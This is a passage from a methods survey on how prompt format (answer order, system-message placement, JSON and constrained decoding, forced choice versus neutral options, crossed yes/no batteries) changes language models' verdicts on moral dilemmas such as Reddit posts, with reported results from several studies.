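| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 67.8% | 69.2% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 | 58.6% | 61.3% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and QwQ-32B | 59.6% | 64.0% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3-mini | 58.9% | 78.4% | 19.5 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparisons because each pairs models built on the same base. Each model was tested on between 1,074 and 1,200 cases, so a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance. Neither pair shows a clear gain from reasoning.

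The o3-mini result is much larger, but o3-mini differs from GPT-4.1 in more than whether it deliberates. The study also selected its sample using GPT-4.1's verdicts, which tends to inflate that model's flip rate. The two Qwen models differ in size, at 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. These figures also combine the effects of order and instruction placement, and the study has no noise floor for the reasoning models, so the remaining disagreement can't all be attributed to format.

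When a model rechecked its own conclusions in all three formats, its verdicts agreed across the formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked them. Difficult posts probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement. The exact figures need some caution because van Nuenen and Sachdeva report rechecking in 45.8% of deliberations in one analysis and 85.6% in another.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave newer models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning switched on and off, or set to low and minimal for Gemini, and compared the majority of three answers in each mode. Replies in both modes began with the verdict, so only hidden reasoning could come before it.

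| Model | Two-way verdict changed | Named ethical framework changed | Mean reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

These rates can't be compared with the 22.8% on the Reddit posts, because a two-option verdict has fewer ways to change than a five-option one, and taking the majority of three answers removes some of the noise. Claude wrote only 33 tokens of reasoning on average, too few to be much of a test of long deliberation. The moral framework each model named, such as utilitarian or deontological, changed more often than its verdict, so the same verdict could come with a different justification.

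Madur also found that reasoning raised the average number of agreeing model pairs from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without it. But he chose those scenarios because of that disagreement, some of which would probably have disappeared on a second run anyway. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement between models was almost unchanged. Huang found that asking recent models for reasoning on yes/no questions changed their biases but did not remove them.

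A replication by Himmelreich (2026), *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, shows how much the apparent stability of reasoning models depends on the case. Earlier researchers had concluded that an OpenAI reasoning model was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The sacrifice involves diverting a runaway trolley in the trolley problem and pushing someone into its path in the footbridge version. Himmelreich tested four wordings on two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, and two standard ones, 100 times each.

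| Case and model | Original wording | "No or Yes" order | Scenario described | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley, o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
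| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

The figures are the share of "Yes" answers. On the trolley problem, GPT-4o's low rate under the original wording came mainly from refusals and evasive replies, which made up 69% of its answers. Both reasoning models' rates were steady on this problem, but so was that of GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason first. On the footbridge problem, GPT-4o's rate was steady, while o3-mini's rose from 2% to 71%. Much of that rise came from a drop in refusals, from 86% of o3-mini's replies under the original wording to none once the prompt described the scenario.

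Himmelreich treats the wordings as equivalent, which is debatable. A person can think an act permissible and still not recommend it, so "Should I push?" and "Is it permissible to push?" may deserve different answers. The "No or Yes" version comes closest in the set to changing only the format, and it moved the reasoning models' "Yes" rates by at most 8 points.

He also ran the original trolley prompt on GPT-4o twice, nine days apart, with the same model version and settings. The share of "Yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. If a researcher had collected verdict-first answers on the first date and explanation-first answers on the second, this drift would have looked like an order effect. Alternating the formats within one session avoids this.

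### Choosing an order

On tasks with a right answer, accuracy could show whether the explanation or the verdict should come first, but the results conflict. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, putting the justification first raised Llama 3.1 8B's fact-checking accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5% to 88.0%. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found significant differences for GPT-4 on three datasets, mostly in favour of predicting first, and none for Gemini 1.5.

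In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether answers met set criteria. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. In seven, it also produced critiques that matched their verdicts better than when the critique came first. They suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can anchor the verdict that follows. The closer match isn't necessarily an advantage, though, because a model that has already given a verdict may write a critique to fit it. The accuracy labels also came from three stronger models rather than from people.

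Explaining first can also lead a model away from the question. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes a model that correctly judged a statement about a picture of food when it answered first. When it reasoned first, it began to consider whether the dish was typical and rejected the statement. Something similar could happen with the tea post if the explanation drifted from whether the man did wrong to whether caffeine is bad for his girlfriend.

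Some evidence also supports asking for the explanation first. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges that normally explained themselves first became less consistent when told to give only a verdict. That experiment removed the explanation instead of moving it after the verdict, so it isn't evidence against verdict-first formats. With those formats, though, a model sometimes names one option and then concludes in favour of the other. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found this in up to 5.5% of comparisons, depending on the judge. In these cases, a parser that keeps the opening label will record the option the model first named instead of the one it finally chose.

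Accuracy cannot determine whether verdict-first or explanation-first is the better format for a Reddit dilemma. The commenters' majority view records what one forum thought, so a format that reproduces it better is better at predicting that forum. Consistency cannot settle the matter either, because a format that made every model return "Other at fault" would be perfectly consistent. Deliberation also does not necessarily bring a verdict closer to the model's real judgment. Readers who regard the first response as the model's disposition will prefer verdict-first, while those interested in its considered view will prefer explanation-first.

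How the result will be used is a better guide. An evaluation of a chatbot that discusses a problem before giving its opinion should ask for the explanation first, and an evaluation of a filter that returns only a label should ask only for a label. If the claim is about the model in general, the researcher needs to test all three conditions on the same posts, with the same wording for the explanation request and repeated runs of each. Publishing how often each verdict occurred in each condition then lets readers see whether the order shifted blame in one direction or only changed which posts received which verdict.

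## Moving the instructions and fixing the output syntax

Chat models receive a conversation as a series of messages, each with a role. The system message usually comes from an application's developer and holds standing instructions, such as what the product is for and how its answers should look. The user message holds what the person types. The software joins the messages into one stream of tokens, with markers showing where each begins, and the model continues the stream.

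The standard prompt in the Reddit dilemma study put the instructions for giving a verdict and the Reddit post in the same user message. In a second version, van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions to the system message and left only the post in the user message.

Moving the instructions to the system message may affect the verdicts for two reasons. Developers commonly train models to follow the system message when it conflicts with the user's, so a model may follow instructions more strictly when they appear there. The move also changes the user's apparent role from someone who wants a text labeled to the man who made the tea, asking whether he is the asshole, so the model may respond more as it would to a person with a problem. The study doesn't test either explanation.

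### What changed when the instructions moved

On the 100 unedited posts, the system version changed 22.5% of verdicts across the four models. The rate was 39% for GPT-4.1, 21% for Qwen2.5-72B, 19% for DeepSeek V3 and 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking for the explanation first changed almost the same share on average, but the models ranked differently. GPT-4.1, which has by far the highest rate here, had the second-lowest in that test.

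The way the researchers selected the posts inflates GPT-4.1's flip rate in the system version, but it also inflates the model's 21% in the explanation-first format. The 18-point gap has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so GPT-4.1 probably did react to something in the system version. Claude's 11% may be mostly noise, since its noise floor was 4.1% to 6.2% even on the more stable full set.

Verdicts that blamed only one side rose from 71.0% to 78.8%. The increase must have come from verdicts against the other party, which rose from 32.8% to at least 40.6%, because blame for the narrator alone was highest in the standard format, at 38.2%.

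GPT-4.1 could account for nearly all of this rise. An increase of 7.8 points across 400 verdicts is about 31 verdicts, and GPT-4.1 alone changed 39. Because of how the posts were sampled, only half of GPT-4.1's original verdicts on them blamed one side alone, which left unusual room for that share to rise. The pooled figure therefore doesn't show that system messages make models generally more decisive.

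### Differences between the two prompts

The templates that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva print for the unedited posts differ, although the two authors describe this condition as moving "identical evaluation instructions" to the system prompt.

| Element | Standard prompt | System version |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the label list | After the post | Before the post |
| Marking of the post | Tags around it | None |
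| Definition of No one at fault | Neither party is to blame, all actions are justified, nobody needs to be held accountable, "Shit happens" | Neither party is to blame, all actions are justified |
| Definition of All at fault | Both are to blame and should be held responsible | Both are to blame |
| Request for reasons | Explain why you chose this label | Explain your judgment |
| Output syntax | None in the printed template | A JSON object with two named fields and no other text |

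The position of the label list may matter most. In the standard prompt, the definitions and the request for an explanation come just before the model's reply. In the system version, the post comes last, and it often ends with the narrator's own question. A researcher could test the effect of position without a system message by putting the instructions before the post in the user message.

The shorter definitions could also have affected the verdicts. The definition of "No one at fault" loses its two most forgiving phrases, which might make a model less likely to choose that verdict and would fit the rise in one-sided blame. This is a guess, but the experiment can't rule it out.

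It is unclear how much the syntax changed between the two conditions. According to the study's methods section, all evaluation prompts requested JSON, but the printed standard template doesn't mention it. The researchers may have requested JSON through a setting in the software that calls the model. If so, the two conditions were more similar than they appear from the templates.

For posts rewritten in the third person, the question also changes from whether the main person is "the asshole" in the standard prompt to whether they are at fault in the system version. This affects the agreement figures for the full 1,200 instances but not the 22.5%, which covers only unedited posts.

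### Asking for a syntax and enforcing it

A researcher can obtain JSON in two ways. One is to ask for it in the prompt and hope that the model complies. The other is constrained decoding, in which software checks each possible next token against a grammar, blocks those that would break it, and rescales the rest:

masked P(token) = P(token) / total probability of all permitted tokens

This guarantees the syntax as long as the reply isn't cut off, but it can also change the verdict, because the software applies the rule one token at a time. Suppose the grammar permits only "Narrator at fault" and "No one at fault". Without this rule, the model would start 20% of its replies with "Narrator", 40% with "No" and 40% with some other word. It would always complete the label after "Narrator". After "No", it would complete the label only a quarter of the time and otherwise write something like "No,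 but he should apologize".

| Verdict | Free writing | Free writing, other replies discarded | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator at fault | 20% | 67% | 33% |
| No one at fault | 10% | 33% | 67% |

With masking, "Narrator" has a probability of 0.2 / 0.6 = 33% at the first step, and "No" has 67%. Once the model has written "No", the grammar forces it to finish the label. Replies that would have criticized the man are recorded as excusing everyone. Labels that start with different and otherwise unlikely tokens, such as arbitrary codes, reduce this risk.

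### Which of the two costs more

Most research on this question uses tasks with right answers, so it measures the effect as lost accuracy. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, compared free text with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. To separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of masking, they ran the same prompt with and without masking. On six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the prompt alone.

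Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, agree that the prompt is the main cause, and argue that masking does no harm when the prompt and the expected format match. They tested eleven open models on arithmetic, competition mathematics and joining the last letters of names. Masking generally matched or improved on the unmasked result. They also offer a proof that, for a fixed piece of reasoning, masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer if the grammar permits that answer, because masking divides the probability by a number no greater than 1.

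The largest gains in Nguyen and colleagues' JSON results seem to come from the parser being able to read more of the replies. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, masking together with a rule that the answer be a whole number raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 42.1% to 71.8%. Without masking, only 58.7% of its replies parsed, and they counted the rest as wrong, even when valid JSON sat inside a code block. Dividing 42.1 by 58.7 gives an accuracy of about 72% among the replies that parsed, the same as with masking. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B gives 91%, also equal to its masked result, so the models' arithmetic apparently did not change.

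Verma (2026), in the self-published book *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports the opposite ranking from 200 GSM8K problems and three open models.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The request raised accuracy for two of the models, and enforcement lowered it for all three. But the evidence that masking lowers accuracy more than the request does comes mainly from Llama, which lost 25.3 points. The other two models lost 1.2 and 4.4 points, which is not far from the average that Lee and colleagues found. The request may have had a different effect in their study because most of their tasks are much harder than GSM8K.

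Llama's loss is harder to explain, especially as Nguyen and colleagues saw a closely related model improve on the same benchmark. One possibility is that the grammar left the model too little room to reason before answering, which can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked GPT-4o for JSON containing only the answer to competition mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 56% to 17%. Adding one field for reasoning raised it to 59%.

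### Long schemas and cut-off replies

A prompt that asks for JSON is usually longer than one that doesn't, so the extra instructions, rather than the syntax, could cause a difference in results. Fan controlled for this with a detailed prose prompt that asked for the same analysis as a long JSON schema but let the model write freely. Each model answered 100 hard mathematics problems.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
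|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The longer instructions lowered Haiku's accuracy by 8 points, and the JSON structure appeared to lower it by another 28. But nearly half of Haiku's JSON replies were cut off at the 2,048-token limit. With a limit of 8,192, its accuracy rose to 84.0%, 4.7 points below its accuracy with the short prompt. None of GPT-4o-mini's replies were cut off, and the higher limit barely helped it. Fan concludes that structure hurts models already near the limit of their abilities, and does so in more than one way.

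Verma ran into the same problem. Qwen3-8B first scored 27.2% in free text because its reasoning mode was on and the token limit cut off its replies before they reached an answer. This made it look as if the format had changed the score by 27 points.

The length of the schema also matters. With one reasoning field and one answer field, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o-mini 58.3%, so neither did clearly worse than with free text. The JSON object in the Reddit study is about as simple, but it puts the judgment before the explanation.

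### Recent closed models

Lee and colleagues tested four closed models with prompts that asked for a format, without masking, and found almost no loss of accuracy in three of them. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points each for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, but fell by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5 nano.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Haiku's poor results under the long schema, which were mostly due to the token limit. There may still be a small effect on very hard problems. Fan found that Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, but with 133 problems the difference was not statistically significant.

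Enforcing a format can still hurt a model that follows format requests well. GPT-5.4 nano did fine with enforced JSON but lost 59 points in mathematics with enforced XML, often filling the answer field with a placeholder instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

Closed models can also change without notice. When Fan repeated the long-schema condition on Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch, while the other conditions he repeated stayed stable. He attributes the drop to a change on the provider's servers, so Sonnet's apparent immunity may not be permanent.

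### What carries over to contested verdicts

A token limit can cut off a reply about the tea post as easily as an algebra solution, and a strict parser can reject a clear verdict because of a code block around it. In the Reddit study, between 2.7% and 4.4% of replies from the reasoning model QwQ-32B had errors, mostly malformed JSON that the researchers had to repair. Researchers should count such failures separately, because recording them as No Verdict would treat a syntax error as a moral position.

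The size of the accuracy loss doesn't carry over to choosing one of five labels for a short story, which takes less working than a competition problem, so a request for JSON might interfere less. But a small change in average accuracy can hide many changed answers. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, average accuracy on the open models was 61.5% in free text and 57.3% when the prompt asked for structure, yet 24.1% of the answers that had been right became wrong. If these averages describe the same answers, the models lost about 15 points of accuracy and gained back nearly 11 on answers that had been wrong, so a quarter of all answers would have switched between right and wrong for a net loss of only 4 points. Some of that may be sampling noise, but a model whose accuracy doesn't change could still give a different verdict on many posts.

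The proof that masking is harmless gives little reassurance here either. It shows that masking raises the probability of the permitted labels, and when one answer is correct, any increase in its probability is an improvement. For the tea post, though, the balance between the labels matters, and masking can change it. In the invented example above, masking raised the probability of both labels, but it raised one much more than the other and reversed which was more likely.

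Restricting the answer to a list also has a different effect when the model is judging blame. Nguyen and colleagues got their most consistent gains by ruling out impossible answers, such as a three-letter reply when the task needed four. The Reddit list rules out the reply that the man was "a bit pushy, but not really to blame", which may be the most accurate statement of the model's view.

Their small test on film reviews is the closest they come to testing verdicts. Limiting the output to "Positive" or "Negative" left accuracy almost unchanged. When they allowed only alternatives such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 points. The prompt still asked for the original words, so the mismatch may have caused some of the loss. The test still shows that changing the label names is a separate change from changing the syntax.

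### Changing one element at a time

To measure the effect of placement, the researcher has to keep everything else the same, word for word, including the definitions, the label names, the request for an explanation, the order of verdict and explanation, and the tags around the post. The instructions should also come before the post in every condition, since a system message always puts them there. Combining the two placements with the two output syntaxes gives four prompts.

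| Placement of instructions | Label in plain text | JSON object requested |
|---|---|---|
| User message | A | B |
| System message | C | D |

Neighbouring cells differ in only one element, so comparing A with C or B with D shows the effect of placement, and comparing A with B or C with D shows the effect of syntax. If the printed templates are complete, the Reddit study compared something like A with D, which differ in both elements.

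Suppose the share of one-sided blame is 71% in A and 79% in D. If C is also at 79% and B at 71%, placement caused the rise. If B is at 79% and C at 71%, the syntax caused it. If both are at 71%, neither change has an effect without the other. For the share of any verdict, written with the letters of the cells:

placement effect = ((C − A) + (D − B)) / 2

syntax effect = ((B − A) + (D − C)) / 2

interaction = (D − B) − (C − A)

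A large interaction means that the effect of placement depends on the syntax, so the researcher should report the placement effect separately for each syntax. Flip rates aren't additive, so the researcher should compare them only between neighbouring cells and against both cells' noise floors. With 100 posts and two runs in each of the four cells, the design needs 800 replies per model.

To measure the effect of enforcement as well, the researcher can add a third column that uses the same JSON prompts with masking turned on. Any difference from the second column then comes from the decoder, provided the parser is lenient enough to read the unmasked replies.

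## Forcing a choice and offering a neutral answer

A forced choice makes a model pick an option even when it would otherwise call the options equal, remain undecided or refuse to judge. A recorded answer of "A" therefore doesn't show whether the model strongly preferred that option or only broke a tie.

Suppose a model can choose X, Y or "no preference", and it chooses X in 6% of runs, Y in 4% and "no preference" in the other 90%. If the researcher removes the neutral answer and the other two keep their ratio, the result is 60% for X and 40% for Y. This apparent moderate preference reflects only the 10% of runs in which the model originally chose X or Y. A small bias can then decide which option gets the majority. If listing an option first adds 15 points to its share, X gets 75% when listed first and 45% when listed second.

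Similarly, none of the Reddit study's five labels fits a model that has all the details and rates the arguments as evenly balanced.

### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 12 studies they could find that had given the test to LLMs. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

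The January 2024 test covered ten models, all 2023 versions. The first prompt showed the four options without telling the model to choose, and later prompts added one of four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest asked the model to answer only with the label. The harshest added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die.

| Model | Picked an option when not forced | Response to forcing |
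|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two versions | 0% | Few or no valid answers under any instruction |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | 0 and 1 of 62 | At least 80.6% valid |
| Llama 2, three sizes | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions, but not with threats |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid under all four instructions |

Of 100 sampled replies that did not pick an option, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 were refusals to answer. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model has to be forced to take a side, its choice is poor evidence about the model. However, models learn through training to disclaim opinions, and a model that does so might still favour one side in an essay.

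In the last experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral wrote about each proposition in settings such as a personal blog, and GPT-4 classified the replies. On 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when it chose from a list of answers but mostly disagreed when it wrote freely. No proposition shifted from disagreement to agreement. GPT-4's labels matched human labels on at least 99% of a sample for each model, so classification errors can't explain a change this large.

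This experiment removed the list of answers but still forced a choice, because the writing prompts required the models to clearly agree or disagree. It therefore measures the effect of replacing the list with a writing task, and doesn't show what the models would have written if they could stay neutral. The two models compared were the ones that had most readily chosen an answer from the list. GPT-4, which had almost always declined to choose, was not included.

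Röttger and colleagues report that the written answers were generally more right-leaning and libertarian. But every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, so a general tendency to agree with listed statements, or to disagree in written answers, could produce the same pattern. Asking about each statement and its opposite would separate a political shift from such a tendency.

### How GPT-4o values lives in different countries

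Forced choices can also produce much more precise claims. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs of outcomes, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and with the outcomes in both orders. They then fitted a number called a utility to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the model chose more often.

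For lives saved in different countries, they fitted a curve to each country's utilities:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

In this formula, *a* measures how strongly the model's choices respond to the number of lives, and *b* sets the level for that country. An exchange rate is the ratio at which lives in two countries have equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

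The logarithm makes these rates very sensitive to a. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. For a hypothetical difference of 0.46, the rate is about 1.6 to 1 when a = 1, but about 10 to 1 when a = 0.2. A large exchange rate can therefore mean that the model treats the countries very differently, or only that its choices respond weakly to the number of lives.

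Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the ranking of countries depended on the lack of a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, using the same 11 countries. One version of the question had four answers, from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B". The other added "no preference" in the middle. They ran every pair three times in each order, for a total of 330 ratings per version.

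GPT-4o appeared to favour some countries over others when it had four answers to choose from. When "no preference" was available as a fifth answer, it chose that every time, and all 11 countries received the same score.

Some of the ranking on the four-point scale could be sampling noise. Each country's score is an average of 60 ratings. If GPT-4o had chosen at random between "somewhat prefer A" and "somewhat prefer B", with equal probability, the highest and lowest of the 11 scores would typically be about 0.07 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Even random scores can be ranked, so the ranking needs to be checked against the spread expected from chance before it is explained.

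The experiment also isn't an exact replication. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and always compared one life with one life, whereas the original study used two answer letters, varied the number of lives and calculated exchange rates from the curves. The comparison between four and five answer options is sound, but Khan and colleagues did not recalculate the ten-to-one figure.

### The case for forced pairs

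Mazeika and colleagues had addressed, before this experiment, the objection that a forced choice produces preferences the model doesn't have. They acknowledge that some models give the same answer, "A" or "B", when the two outcomes are swapped, and they interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has no neutral option. Averaging the two orders turns a constant "A" into a 50/50 split, so the two outcomes get equal fitted utilities.

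In one example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. Position decided the answer only when the two were worth about the same. Across many models, averaging the orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

The researchers also point to the consistency of the choices. If a model broke ties at random, it would often prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a loop. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed similar when they changed the language, the wording of the question or the option labels. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

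These results make it unlikely that the choices are all noise, but they can't distinguish a preference from a consistent rule for breaking ties. Suppose GPT-4o regards all lives as equally valuable and, when forced to choose, always names the poorer country. It would give the same answer in both orders and in most wordings, and its choices would form no loops. The fitted utilities would show a clear ranking, even though the model would choose "no preference" whenever that option was available.

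Averaging results over both option orders also can't show that a model that always answers "A" is indifferent. A strong bias toward "A" could hide a weak preference, and the average would still be 50/50.

The neutral answer is open to a similar doubt. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's when asked directly, while its many separate choices suggest that it does. On this reading, training encourages the answer "no preference", and the forced pairs reveal the model's underlying preferences. Khan and colleagues conclude instead that the answers are largely constructed in response to the question format, which is close to the co-production view.

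A comparison of unequal numbers would help to show whether "no preference" means that GPT-4o counts lives equally or that it is avoiding the question. At one life against one, a model that counts every life equally faces a tie, so "no preference" is the natural answer. At five American lives against one Japanese life, there is no tie. GPT-4o would save the one Japanese person if it valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, and the five Americans if it counted lives equally. If it chose the five when it could also answer "no preference", the ten-to-one exchange rate would not describe its choices in that format. If it still answered "no preference", the neutral option would look more like a way to avoid the question.

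A neutral option matters less when the cases are not ties. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked models to rate job applicants' cover letters on scales of four, five and six points, where only the five-point scale has a midpoint. The average ratings differed significantly between the scales on five of six cultural dimensions, but the effects were only between 0.03 and 0.09. Asking for reasons before the rating had effects of up to 0.77.

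### Separating the verdict from the word "no"

Asking a question with its answer options in both orders reveals any tendency to choose an option because of its position, but in a yes/no question each verdict is also tied to an answer word and a printed position. If a model answers "no" when asked whether it opposes the man's attempt to talk his girlfriend out of her tea, it could look more favourable to him because of a tendency to choose that verdict, the word "no" or the position where "no" was printed.

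Huang separates them with a set of prompts that varies each factor independently, which he calls a crossed battery. Replacing "oppose" with "approve" reverses whether "no" favors the man, and printing "no or yes" reverses the order of the answers. The invented numbers below describe a model with no overall leaning for or against him.

| Question | Options as printed | "Yes" answers | Answers favouring the man |
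|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | Yes or no | 30% | 30% |
| Do you oppose? | Yes or no | 30% | 70% |
| Do you approve? | No or yes | 40% | 40% |
| Do you oppose? | No or yes | 40% | 60% |

A researcher who used only the first prompt would report that the model mostly disapproves, and one who used only the second would report that it mostly sides with the man. The average of the last column is 50%, which is the model's position once the biases cancel out. The biases themselves come from comparing the rows:

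flip contrast = share favouring the man under "approve" − share under "oppose"

word pull = (contrast with yes first + contrast with no first) / 2

position pull = (contrast with yes first − contrast with no first) / 2

The contrast is 30 − 70 = −40 points with "yes" first and 40 − 60 = −20 points with "no" first. The word pull is therefore −30 points, towards "no", and the position pull is −10 points, towards the option printed last. A researcher who reversed only the question and kept "yes" first would measure the sum of the two, −40 points.

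The word pull still mixes a tendency to choose the word "no" with a tendency to reject the statement. To separate them, Huang replaces the words with letters, so that "A" means yes in half the prompts and "B" means yes in the other half. These numbers are again invented, and are averages over the printed order.

| Question | A means yes | B means yes |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | 65% favour the man | 55% favour the man |
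| Do you oppose? | 35% favour the man | 45% favour the man |

The share favouring the man averages 60% under "approve" and 40% under "oppose". The model therefore leans 20 points toward agreeing with whichever statement it sees, even though "yes" is not one of the answers. Huang calls this verdict attachment. The model is also 10 points more likely to favour the man when "A" is the answer that favours him.

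If the same 20-point pull toward agreeing affected the first table, the pull toward the word "no" must have been 50 points to leave a net −30. If that pull had been only 20 points, the two would have cancelled. Reversing the question would then have shown no effect of wording, and the researcher would have missed both biases.

### What the crossed battery found

Huang ran the battery on ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort. The 23 resulting configurations produced 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, 18 of which are in the main analysis. The values below run from −1 to +1, and an asterisk marks those whose 95% interval includes zero.

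| Model | Flip contrast | Word pull | Position pull | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08* | −0.03* | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 has the worst bias of all the configurations and Luna has almost none by the usual test, which only reverses the question. Sonnet 4.5's bias comes from the word "no" and its place on the page, and nearly disappears when the answers are letters. Luna, by contrast, has a strong tendency to affirm the statement, but only when the answers are not "yes" and "no". Claude Sonnet 5 resembles Luna, with verdict attachment of +0.26 and +0.32 in its two configurations and flip contrasts of only +0.07 and +0.12.

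Luna's attachment appeared with every set of labels that Huang fully crossed, so the letters "A" and "B" did not cause it. But it depended on the question's wording. Huang's main prompts changed only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose". When he rewrote the whole question so that "yes" endorsed the other course of action, the attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that included zero. The +0.42 is therefore good evidence that an ordinary flip test can miss a large bias, but weaker evidence that Luna generally prefers to say yes.

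Every configuration had at least one bias whose interval excluded zero. Huang did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons, so some would exclude zero by chance. But if there were no real bias and the five estimates per configuration were independent, only about 23% of configurations would have such an interval, and he found at least one in all of them. The large number of trials makes each estimate precise for these dilemmas, but 18 dilemmas are a small sample of moral questions.

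More reasoning helped unevenly. Sonnet 4.5's flip contrast moved 0.70 closer to zero, while Luna's stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three levels of reasoning effort. Luna's verdict attachment did fall, from +0.42 to +0.22, an improvement the usual test would not have detected.

### Biases appear near a tie

A bias can change the answer only when the model is fairly close to undecided. Huang describes this with a curve:

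probability of endorsing an action = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's stance on the action, which Huang estimates from separate graded ratings. The strength of the format's pull is m, and the sign is plus when the format favours the action and minus when it favours the alternative. When s is small, the model switches sharply from one answer to the other as its stance changes. The function σ converts any number into a probability.

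With m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the two formats give 73% and 27% for a model that is exactly undecided (θ = 0), and 99% and 95% for one that clearly favours the action (θ = 0.8). The pull is equally strong in both cases, but the gap shrinks from 46 percentage points to 4.

A small average bias can therefore mean either that the format has little effect on the model or that the researcher chose easy cases. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and the answer word still barely affected its answers, which is a sign of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. Its average bias was also small, but the fitted curves suggest two substantial effects in opposite directions. Researchers therefore can't use clear Reddit posts to show that a format is safe for ambiguous ones.

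### Survey respondents have the same problem

Leaving "don't know" off a questionnaire also changes people's answers, because some respondents who would have chosen it pick a side instead. Survey researchers have run experiments on question form for decades, including those in Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Both Huang and Röttger et al. use this work as a precedent, but they report that models are much more sensitive to question form than people are.

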